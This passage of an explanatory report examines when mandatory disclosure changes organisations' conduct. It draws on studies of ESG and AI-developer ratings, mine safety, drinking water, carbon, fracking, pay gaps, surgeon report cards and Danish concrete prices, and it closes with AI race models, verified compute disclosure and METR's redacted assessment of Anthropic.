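Rating organisations also score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, and investors use these scores to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six major ESG raters. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Different agencies' credit ratings of companies agree far more closely.

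To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories. They then divided the disagreement among three causes:

- **Scope**, meaning that raters include different subjects, accounted for 38 per cent. One rater may consider a company's lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement**, meaning that raters assess the same subject differently, accounted for 56 per cent. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.
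- **Weight**, meaning that raters disagree about the importance of each subject, accounted for 6 per cent.

A rater that gave a company a good score in one category also tended to give it good scores in others, which suggests that an analyst's overall impression of a company may influence its score in each category.

Charity raters disagree for the same reasons. CharityWatch differs from other raters in scope, because it counts large reserves against a charity's grade, and in measurement, because of how it treats fundraising leaflets. A disclosure regime can reduce disagreement over measurement by defining each figure and requiring everyone to publish it. It can't settle which figures matter, and raters with different purposes have good reason to choose different ones.

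### Rating AI developers without a common filing

Raters of AI developers have no equivalent of Form 990 to work from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they publish about their main foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The researchers draw on public documents and on information from the companies, which can contest their scores before publication.

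The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the compute used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

The averages of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The fall therefore does not mean that every company became more secretive. Each indicator is worth one point, so an important disclosure earns the same credit as a minor one. Like Candid's seals, the index rewards companies for publishing information, whatever it reveals about their conduct.

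The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, tries to grade AI companies' conduct in its AI Safety Index. Its staff use public documents and a company questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling AI that might surpass humans. Independent experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averages the grades.

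Eight experts graded eight companies for the December 2025 edition. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass humans.

Experts can assess whether a safety policy is any good, which a checklist cannot do. But another panel might set a different standard for a C, and the institute's campaigning gives companies a reason to question its choice of indicators. The experts also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. A company that runs careful safety tests but publishes nothing about them may get the same grade as one that runs none.

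The two indices overlap only partly, and IBM, rated the most transparent company in one, does not appear in the other. Neither includes a routine outside audit of the companies' statements. Charity raters can at least compare a doubtful Form 990 with audited accounts or a fundraiser's report to a state. Someone who doubts an AI company's questionnaire answer usually has no other records to check it against.

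## Whether disclosure changes what organisations do

An organisation can report better figures without improving its conduct. Charities near a star-rating threshold, for instance, improve their ratios partly by reclassifying costs. To find out whether disclosure changes conduct, researchers need to measure it before and after the rule takes effect, and compare the results with those of similar organisations that the rule does not cover.

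Researchers usually compare changes at organisations that must disclose with changes at those that need not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose serious accidents fall from 10 to 7 a year at factories that must publish their safety records, and from 10 to 9 at factories that need not. Researchers would attribute a fall of two to the rule, because the other one would probably have happened anyway. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

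The effect of the Toxics Release Inventory is hard to measure. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon point out in *Internalizing Externalities* (2025) that researchers have no data on factories' emissions from before the inventory began, so they still dispute how much of the later fall in releases was due to publication. The evidence is better for several newer rules.

### Mine-safety records in company accounts

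In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia then added a clause on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a large reform of financial regulation that was before Congress. Companies that file accounts with the SEC and operate American mines must now list serious safety violations, deaths, legal actions and proposed fines in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which sends miners out of the affected area, a US company must also report it in a separate filing within four business days.

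The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate, had already been posting these facts on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the website listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary. To find the ultimate parent of the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming, a reader had to trace it from the Bridger Coal Company to PacifiCorp, then to MidAmerican Energy, and finally to the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. Berkshire's annual report for 2014 listed the mine's violations in one table with those of its other mines. Researchers can therefore use the law to measure the effect of putting information before investors separately from the effect of making it public.

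*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) uses records from 2002 to 2013 to compare about 2,700 mines whose owners file with the SEC to about 23,500 whose owners do not. It adjusts for lasting differences between mines and for changes that affected all mines in a given year.

After the law took effect, citations for violations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent at the SEC filers' mines relative to the others. Injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work fell by 13 per cent. At these mines' average injury rate, that is about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reached the same conclusion.

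As safety improved, coal mined per hour of work at these mines fell by 7.1 per cent relative to other mines. If a miner costs $25 an hour and produces four tons an hour that sell for $50 each, wages are 12.5 per cent of revenue, so the fall in productivity would raise labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. Companies also became slightly more likely to close their most dangerous mines. Christensen and colleagues do not assess whether the gain in safety was worth the cost.

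The falls in citations and injuries suggest that the mines became safer. Inspectors could have become more lenient because a serious citation now did more damage to the company. But if they had been downgrading serious violations, minor citations would have risen, and these fell too, even though companies do not have to publish them. Companies are also unlikely to have hidden the injuries, because concealing one that keeps a miner at home for a week is difficult and can lead to prison.

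Public anger after the explosion is harder to rule out. Listed companies may have felt it more than private ones, so they might have improved without the new law. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when fatal accidents in West Virginia led Congress to pass a safety law that covered all mines. Newspaper coverage and internet searches about mine safety also rose sharply that year, yet mines owned by listed companies and those owned by private ones responded alike. The two groups had also followed similar trends in the years before the 2010 law. Public anger is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the 2010 explosion killed about twice as many people as the 2006 accidents and may have put more pressure on listed companies.

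Investors reacted more to the filings than they had to the website. Before the law, share prices barely moved in the five trading days after an imminent danger order. Once companies had to announce the orders, prices fell by an average of 0.7 per cent. Among companies that made several announcements, the first lowered the share price by about 2 per cent and later ones by about 0.5 per cent, which suggests that investors learned something new from the first. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more after an announcement than after a website posting alone. Funds that advertise socially responsible investment reduced theirs the most.

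These market results are less certain than the safety results. Several fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Of the 151 companies covered by the law, 114 made no such announcement between 2010 and 2014, so most companies must have been responding to the prospect of a market penalty or to something else. Senior executives had to certify reports that now included their company's safety record, which may have embarrassed them or drawn their attention to safety. Christensen and colleagues could not separate this effect from investor pressure. They warn that the findings may not apply to private companies, which have no share price to protect.

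### Water reports for customers

Since a 1996 law, American community water systems have had to prepare an annual report that tells customers about any violations of drinking-water standards. The first reports covered 1998. The method of publication depends on the number of people served:

- up to 500: the system supplies the report on request
- 501 to 9,999: it publishes the report, for example in a local newspaper
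- 10,000 or more: it posts the report to customers
- 100,000 or more: it also puts the report online.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examines 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger systems that had to mail their reports to customers reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Their severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group on disclosure.

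The same researchers and a colleague later studied 46,900 drinking water systems across the country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023). They matched each system above a size limit with a similar one below it and found that the duty to publish reduced health violations by about 33 per cent, or one violation a year for every 25 systems. The reduction lasted until at least 2001, when the data end. Mailing the report to every customer had no clear additional effect.

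Customers are unlikely to have caused this improvement by taking their business elsewhere. Nearly every water system is a local monopoly, and people drink only about 3 per cent of the water they use at home, so even a complete switch to bottled water would hardly reduce a system's sales. Political pressure is a possible cause, but the effect did not vary consistently with customers' income, race, education or voting. Baker and colleagues think that the operators most likely improved their own procedures. The operators already knew about the violations, which they had been reporting to the EPA for years, but the law may have made them work harder to fix the problems. The researchers could not test this because they had no data on procedures.

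Baker and colleagues could no longer detect a national effect when they left out systems that serve at least 10,000 people and adjusted for size as in their main analysis. Larger systems may therefore account for much of the improvement. Those systems also had to post their reports, which makes the finding that posting added little less certain.

The violation data are incomplete too. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 per cent of health violations to the EPA. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some systems timed or repeated their sampling in ways that avoided violations, and a national study could not check for this without paper records from every system. Baker and colleagues did test whether systems had killed more microbes by adding more disinfectant, which can create carcinogenic by-products. They found no increase in by-product violations,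 but such violations were rare, and several by-products had no legal limit at the time.

### Carbon totals in UK annual reports

In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies incorporated there to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. As with the mines, much of this information was already public but scattered. The European Union's emissions trading system published verified emissions for each large industrial plant, but to get a company's total, a reader had to work out which plants it owned and add up the figures.

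In *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) estimated that emissions fell by 14 to 18 per cent at the UK companies relative to a control group. Production costs rose by 9 per cent, but sales rose by almost as much. For the later journal version, the researchers added up the plants' emissions for 24 UK companies and about 100 listed companies in other European countries, and found that emissions fell by about 8 per cent more at the UK companies. The trading system measured plants the same way before and after the UK law, so the companies could not make emissions appear to fall by changing how they calculated the total in their annual reports. The UK companies' gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, did not change significantly.

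The journal version's estimate is well below the 2020 paper's. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a fall of about 16 per cent after the same law, using companies' voluntarily reported figures and data providers' estimates. The studies all found a fall, but its size depends heavily on the data and the companies included.

Even the lower figure may exaggerate the benefit to the climate. The plant data cover only what a company burns or releases itself. If it shuts its own coal-fired generator and buys electricity from a coal power station, its direct emissions fall but global emissions may not. The same law introduced reporting on other environmental matters, which may have contributed to the change. The group of 24 companies is also small.

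### Fracking wells and local pressure

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into deep rock. The wells also bring up very salty wastewater, which can spill into streams. Between 2010 and 2015, American states began to require operators to disclose the location of each newly fractured well, the operator's name and the chemicals used. Most of this information went into an online register called FracFocus. Operators could withhold a chemical's name if they showed it was a trade secret.

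The states' rules began at different times, which gave researchers the staggered start that Leuz and Wysocki had recommended. Bonetti and colleagues used more than 325,000 water readings from 16 states to compare areas with fracking and nearby areas without it. They tracked bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are abundant in fracking wastewater. After the rules began, concentrations fell by 9 to 14 per cent, although the change in bromide was generally too small to distinguish from chance.

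The timing of pollution from individual wells supports this result. Salt levels usually rise three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. These rises were 22 per cent smaller under the disclosure rules, and spills became less common. Drilling declined only slightly, so most of the improvement came from companies handling wastewater more carefully. Salt levels did not fall significantly in areas that had only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover.

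The water quality readings came from public monitoring stations, so fracking operators could not have produced the improvement by filing false figures. The disclosure rules did not require them to report pollution figures at all. Outsiders mainly learned who was drilling, where and with what, which helped them direct their complaints. Local news coverage, protests and volunteering for groups opposed to fracking all increased after the rules took effect. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and where listed companies owned more of the wells.

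The main doubt is whether states passed these rules because public concern was already forcing operators to improve. Bonetti and colleagues tested whether public pressure, politics or economic conditions explained when states acted, and concluded that the timing was plausibly unrelated to other causes of cleaner water. They also adjusted for new rules on wastewater and drilling. The evidence on newspapers and protests is weaker, since counties with them may differ in other ways. The benefit to health is also unclear, because earlier research found that fracking usually left these salts well below toxic levels.

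### Pay gaps at Danish firms

A 2006 Danish law required firms with at least 35 employees to report pay statistics for men and women to their staff. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, used government records on employers and their staff to compare firms covered by the law with slightly smaller ones. The pay gap narrowed by 2 percentage points, or 13 per cent of its earlier size.

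Most of the change came from slower pay growth for men. Suppose men at a firm earn 100 and women 85, and both would normally get a 4 per cent rise. If the firm gives women 4 per cent and men 2 per cent, women still earn 88.4, but the gap shrinks from 15 to about 13 per cent of men's pay. Whether this counts as success depends on whether legislators wanted a smaller gap or higher pay for women. The firms' total wage bill fell, but their profits did not rise, probably because productivity also fell. The evidence is strongest for firms close to the threshold, and large employers that get more public attention might respond differently.

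### What makes organisations respond

The evidence that these rules changed conduct is stronger than the evidence of why they did. The mining and UK studies suggest that investors influenced companies. A version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* reports that share prices rose at companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and fell at those that disclosed high ones. It attributes the reduction in emissions to pressure from large investors, competitors and other groups. Customers can have a similar influence where they have a choice, as diners did in Los Angeles. The fracking study suggests that local campaigners can also apply pressure, even if they are not customers.

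Managers may also respond to their own figures, which seems the best explanation for the water systems. They can learn from other organisations' filings as well. Bonetti and colleagues cite a study that attributes falls in emissions at large American facilities mainly to companies comparing themselves with one another.

These differences affect how far a result applies elsewhere. A rule that works because investors sell shares may do little at a private company with a few loyal owners. One that works through local protest needs people nearby who care about what is disclosed, and works better if journalists report it. A rule that works by making managers notice a figure can succeed even if no outsider reads it, but it gives no new reason to act to a manager who already knows the figure and is content with it.

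### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked the worst.

The risk adjustment cannot include everything a surgeon sees. Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2 per cent risk of dying, and 10 frail ones, each with a 12 per cent risk. The official formula misses some signs of frailty and puts the risk for those 10 at 6 per cent. It predicts 2.4 deaths, but the surgeon can expect 3, or 25 per cent more. If the surgeon refuses the frail patients, both numbers fall to 1.8, and the surgeon's score improves without any gain in skill.

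Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give two further reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients. A poor surgeon may do almost as well as a good one with healthy patients, so poor surgeons can make the difference harder to see by treating only those. Each surgeon also performs a limited number of operations, so a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's ranking even if the formula is right on average. In a survey they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

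Earlier studies had found that death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell sharply. But those studies counted only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away people who would have benefited from it, the death rate among those they treat can fall while more heart patients die overall.

Dranove and colleagues therefore examined elderly Americans who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so report cards were unlikely to change who arrived at hospital with one. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. Bypass operations increased, but surgeons performed more of them on healthier patients and fewer on sicker ones. Costs rose and patients' health outcomes worsened, particularly among the sickest.

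The report cards also did some good. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a larger share of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. The study covers only two states that published report cards, and only the few years after they began. Some hospitals took steps to improve their care, and the benefits may have appeared later. But because of the short-term harm, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off overall.

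Their method also suggests a better design, in which a state would publish results for everyone who arrives at a hospital with a given condition, including those who do not have surgery. Hospitals would then gain less by refusing to operate, although they could still try to send difficult patients elsewhere.

### Published salaries and departing managers

People can also react strongly to a disclosed figure that is a poor guide to misconduct. In 2010, California required cities to put their employees' salaries online after a scandal over very high pay in the small city of Bell. *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas, 2017) compared cities that had not previously disclosed salaries with cities that already had. In the newly disclosing cities, top managers' pay fell by about 7 per cent relative to the others, and their quit rate rose by 75 per cent. At that rate, if 8 managers in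 100 would normally have quit in a year, 14 would do so after disclosure.

Mas found larger cuts where pay was high in absolute terms, but not where it was high for the city's size and circumstances. This suggests that officials were responding to public dislike of high salaries in general, because cuts should have been largest where pay was high for the city if disclosure had mainly helped residents to identify waste. The comparison between cities is limited because those that had disclosed salaries voluntarily may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear whether the managers who left were capable or overpaid.

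### When disclosure is likely to work

Judging from a small number of studies, a disclosure regime seems most likely to succeed under four conditions: identifiable people use the figure, they have the power to respond to it, it measures the harm or something close to it, and organisations have few ways to improve it without improving their conduct. A regime can sometimes succeed without meeting all four. Water suppliers' violations fell even though customers had little power to respond, and fracking spills became less common even though operators disclosed chemicals and locations instead of spills. The last condition deserves the most attention from legislators, because when it isn't met, as with the surgeons, disclosure can do more harm than having no rule.

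| Condition | Where it held | Where it was weak or absent | What a law can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable user | Investors and analysts already read the reports in which mine owners list violations | Few outsiders traced mines on the inspectorate's website to their parent companies | Publish figures where users already look, under the parent company's name |
| A power to respond | Funds could sell mining shares, and residents could protest against a named operator | Water customers could not change supplier | Connect the filing to a decision, such as a purchase, an investment or a permit |
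| A figure close to the harm | Water systems reported violations of health standards | A high salary does not by itself show that a city is wasting money | Measure the harm directly, or explain what the figure leaves out |
| Few ways to improve the figure without improving conduct | Mine owners could not easily hide serious injuries or inspectors' citations | Surgeons could refuse sick patients, and auditors in Gujarat could report false readings | Count everyone affected, and check filings against evidence that the filer does not control |

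## Disclosure among competing firms

Competitors can read a public filing as easily as investors can. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the loss a firm suffers when competitors learn from its disclosures. Suppose a small manufacturer is the only maker of a certain boat fitting and keeps 30 per cent of its sales as profit. Its income statement would show a larger firm that the fitting is worth copying, and would show customers that they can bargain for a lower price.

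A firm can avoid much of this cost by showing its accounts privately to its bank and owners. Breuer points out that firms that choose not to publish presumably expect to lose more than they would gain by publishing. The case for requiring them to publish must therefore rest on benefits to others, including their rivals, who can use the filings to find good investments and avoid repeating market research.

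Suppose publication costs each of ten firms £5,000, and each filing is worth £1,000 to each of the other nine firms. No firm publishes by choice. If the law requires all ten to publish, each loses £5,000 but gains £9,000 from reading the other filings. A firm with an unusually profitable secret might lose £50,000 and gain only £9,000, so it has good reason to oppose the law. But regulators can't assume that every such objection is sincere. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, note that a firm may cite proprietary costs to hide other reasons for avoiding scrutiny.

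### Effects on market structure

Breuer used differences in size thresholds between European countries to study whole industries. Suppose one country requires firms with at least 50 employees to publish full accounts, and another sets the threshold at 100. The two thresholds cover nearly the same firms in an industry where almost every firm has more than 200 employees, but the lower one covers far more firms in an industry where many have 50 to 100. If the industry with smaller firms attracts more new firms in the country with the lower threshold, and the other industry shows no such difference, publication is a likely cause.

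Some firms shrink to stay below a threshold, which would distort a simple count of the firms covered. Breuer therefore applied each country's thresholds to one standard set of firm sizes for each industry, instead of to the country's actual firm sizes.

Requiring another 10 per cent of an industry's firms to publish full accounts raised the average rate at which new firms entered by 6 per cent. More firms also left, market shares became less concentrated and profit margins became more alike. These results support firms' belief that publication helps their competitors.

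By contrast, requiring another 10 per cent of firms to have an audit lowered the entry rate by 11 per cent, probably because an audit is a fixed cost that burdens small entrants most. Breuer found no clear effect of publication on productivity. Productivity appeared to rise slightly on some measures and its growth to fall on others, but neither result was consistent.

### Effects on innovation

More competition can discourage innovation if rivals copy a profitable idea before its inventor has recovered the cost. Breuer and colleagues tested this with the same differences between thresholds, using innovation surveys from up to 26 European countries between 2000 and 2018. Firms answered statistical offices or research centres in confidence, so they had little reason to leave out innovations they wanted to keep from competitors.

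Breuer and colleagues estimated that requiring another 10 per cent of firms to publish lowered the share of innovating firms by 5 per cent. If 40 firms in 100 would otherwise have introduced something new, about 38 would. The average firm spent less on innovation, but the researchers found no fall in an industry's total spending, because a few firms, mostly large ones, spent more. The effect on firms that had to publish was negative, while other firms benefited from the information.

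Profit margins and sales from products new to the market also fell as publication spread. Firms could raise money more easily, but this did not offset the loss of secrecy. Innovations that firms developed themselves became less common, while imitations did not.

A separate test comes from Germany, which barely enforced its publication rules until 2007, when it began to do so under pressure from the European Union. The rules applied only to limited-liability firms, so the researchers compared local industries where such firms were common with those where they were rare. Innovation fell more where more firms had to publish. In this test total spending fell too, mainly in small local markets with only one or two firms, where few others could learn from the filings.

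These studies do not show whether society lost overall. Innovation surveys count small improvements as well as important ones, and some of the lost projects may have been worth little. The shift towards large firms may have happened simply because the thresholds changed only smaller firms' duties, while the largest firms had to publish under every country's rules. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a law that covers a handful of very large companies.

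### How published prices helped concrete firms

The entry results suggest that publication increases competition, but it can also reduce it. In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. Firms had public price lists but gave customers confidential discounts that averaged between 25 and 31 per cent. The council hoped that builders would use the real prices to shop around.

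Denmark's competition authority collected invoices from 18 ready-mixed concrete production sites in three regions and published each site's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices, usually about three months later. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices then rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, when general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

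Publication can raise prices by exposing price cuts to rivals. In a simple example, two firms each have costs of 60 per load, charge 90 and sell 50 loads a quarter, for a profit of 1,500 each. If one secretly cuts its price to 80 and wins all 100 loads, it earns 2,000, a gain of 500 a quarter until its rival finds out. Once the rival matches the price, each firm earns only 1,000. A firm that expects its rival to find out within a quarter would gain 500 once and then earn 500 less than before in every later quarter. It therefore has little reason to cut its price, and both firms can keep charging 90 without speaking to each other.

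The timing in Aarhus fits this explanation. The council published the first figures on 8 April 1994 and the second on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four sites that served the city rose by 20 to 25 per cent, then levelled off. Prices had varied by up to 30 per cent around the average, but the variation shrank to 2 to 4 per cent and the largest discounts disappeared.

Albaek and colleagues considered other causes. Construction was recovering from a recession, but Denmark produced less concrete in 1994 than in 1991. In 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, the plants used only about 41 per cent of their capacity. Wages and energy prices had barely moved, and cement had become cheaper. The average price of all Danish concrete, most of which the council did not report on, also rose much less than the published prices.

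The evidence lacks prices from before January 1994, prices from regions outside the scheme and figures on each firm's costs. But American research on railways supports the same conclusion, since freight rates rose after Congress required railways to disclose the terms of individual contracts. The Danish council stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that list prices and real prices had converged only because real prices had risen.

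Reliable figures may have made the problem worse. Albaek and colleagues explain that a trade association could not easily have run the same scheme, because a firm that gives secret discounts has reason to misreport them. The council collected invoices, so each firm could trust the figures about its rivals. The danger is greatest when a few firms sell nearly identical goods and the filings show what each one recently charged. Annual accounts are much less useful for tracking rivals' prices, because they combine thousands of sales into one figure.

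### When knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous

AI developers compete to build more capable models as well as to sell them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

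In the model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

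Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could overtake it with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to that team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so it would take the risk. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level until the other team gains nothing by overtaking, which happens at 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the race is most dangerous when the leading teams are close.

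*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes its three information conditions: teams know no team's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to a maximum equally likely. Solving the model for two teams gives the following chances of disaster.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
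|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. A team that does not know whether it is ahead has reason to be fairly careful, while one that knows it is weak must take more risks to have a chance of winning. Real developers already know a good deal about their own models, so a disclosure law would mainly move them from the fourth column to the fifth. That move leaves the risk unchanged in the first example, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third.

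The model also assumes a single race, one winner and teams that cannot make or enforce an agreement. The information is about the teams' capabilities, and no team can publish proof of its precautions. An experiment with human participants supports part of the argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could progress faster by taking unsafe actions, but these increased their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants who fell behind were more inclined to take unsafe actions. A company that learns from a public report that it is behind might react similarly, although a disaster in the model harms everyone, while participants in the experiment risked only their own setback.

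### How disclosure could support restraint

A cautious developer may want to slow down but fear that its rivals will not. Verified disclosure could help by letting it prove that it has slowed down. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that audited reports on compute use would let companies show, for example, what share goes to AI research and development.

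Suppose two developers each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each would rather hold back as long as the other does. If a developer thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of holding back, it can expect 0.9 on average from holding back and 1.3 from racing, so it races. If an audited report raises that chance to 90 per cent, the averages become 2.7 and 1.9, so the developer holds back.

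Restraint is harder to sustain if racing alone is worth 4, because each developer then does better in any given quarter by racing, whatever the other does. Regular reports can still help by exposing cheating sooner. A developer that cheats gains 1 each quarter until its rival finds out, then loses 2 each quarter because both are racing. The same calculation discouraged Danish concrete firms from cutting prices, although their restraint came at their customers' expense, whereas developers that slowed down could reduce a danger to everyone. Reports cannot deter cheating, however, if one quarter's head start is enough to win the race.

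*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh that supports this side of the argument. In the model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This finding differs from the 2013 result largely because the firms can respond to each other over time.

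The race argument therefore applies best when a filing shows how close the leading developers are, omits their precautions, and leaves no time to respond before someone wins. Disclosure can support restraint only if the filing measures the activity developers are supposed to limit, every serious competitor files, and reports appear before cheating can decide the race. Developers must also prefer a slower race to a fast one they might win.

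Auditors must also be able to find activity that a developer has left out of its disclosures. Lifland warns that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, says that the technical tools for checking compliance with an international agreement are not ready to deploy. A treaty made now would probably have to rely on inspectors, satellites and shutting down data centres.

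### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A case in November 2026 showed how the public's interest in disclosure can conflict with a developer's interest in secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be from 1.3 to 3 times.

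According to METR's account in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an article by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys and data on training compute, and conducted about 15 interviews. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it.

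Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the details commercially sensitive and said they could give others "a roadmap" for accelerating.

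Commercial secrecy and safety are both plausible reasons for the redactions, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the missing text each one explains. A company can describe ordinary commercial secrecy as a safety measure, and the same redaction may serve both purposes. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. But they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, which matters because METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

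The arrangement revealed a discrepancy between the public and private versions of an earlier report, which readers of the public version alone could not have found. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

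### Ways to protect secrets

A disclosure regime can limit what competitors learn without letting filers keep everything private. The main tools protect different kinds of information, and each has a drawback for readers.

| Tool | What it keeps from competitors | What readers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: totals or percentages instead of details | Individual prices, projects and customers | The ability to compare those details or notice changes within a total |
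| Ranges instead of exact figures | The precise amount | Changes within a range |
| Delayed publication | Current plans | The chance to respond promptly |
| Simultaneous release | Rivals' figures, until every firm has filed | Early access to the first filings |
| A confidential layer for auditors or the government | The detailed evidence | The ability to check the conclusions |

Danish builders could have learned the going rate for concrete from a regional average without any seller learning which of its rivals had cut prices, but the builders would not have known which seller was cheapest. Averages do little to conceal each firm's figures when very few firms contribute to them. If two firms sold an average of 50 loads, the one that sold 60 knows that the other sold 40.

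*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI developers publish the percentage of their compute that goes to each use. Percentages conceal a company's total compute, but they can also conceal growth. If a company uses half its compute for capabilities research (work to make AI models more able) and then doubles its total, the compute for that research also doubles, but the published figure stays at 50 per cent.

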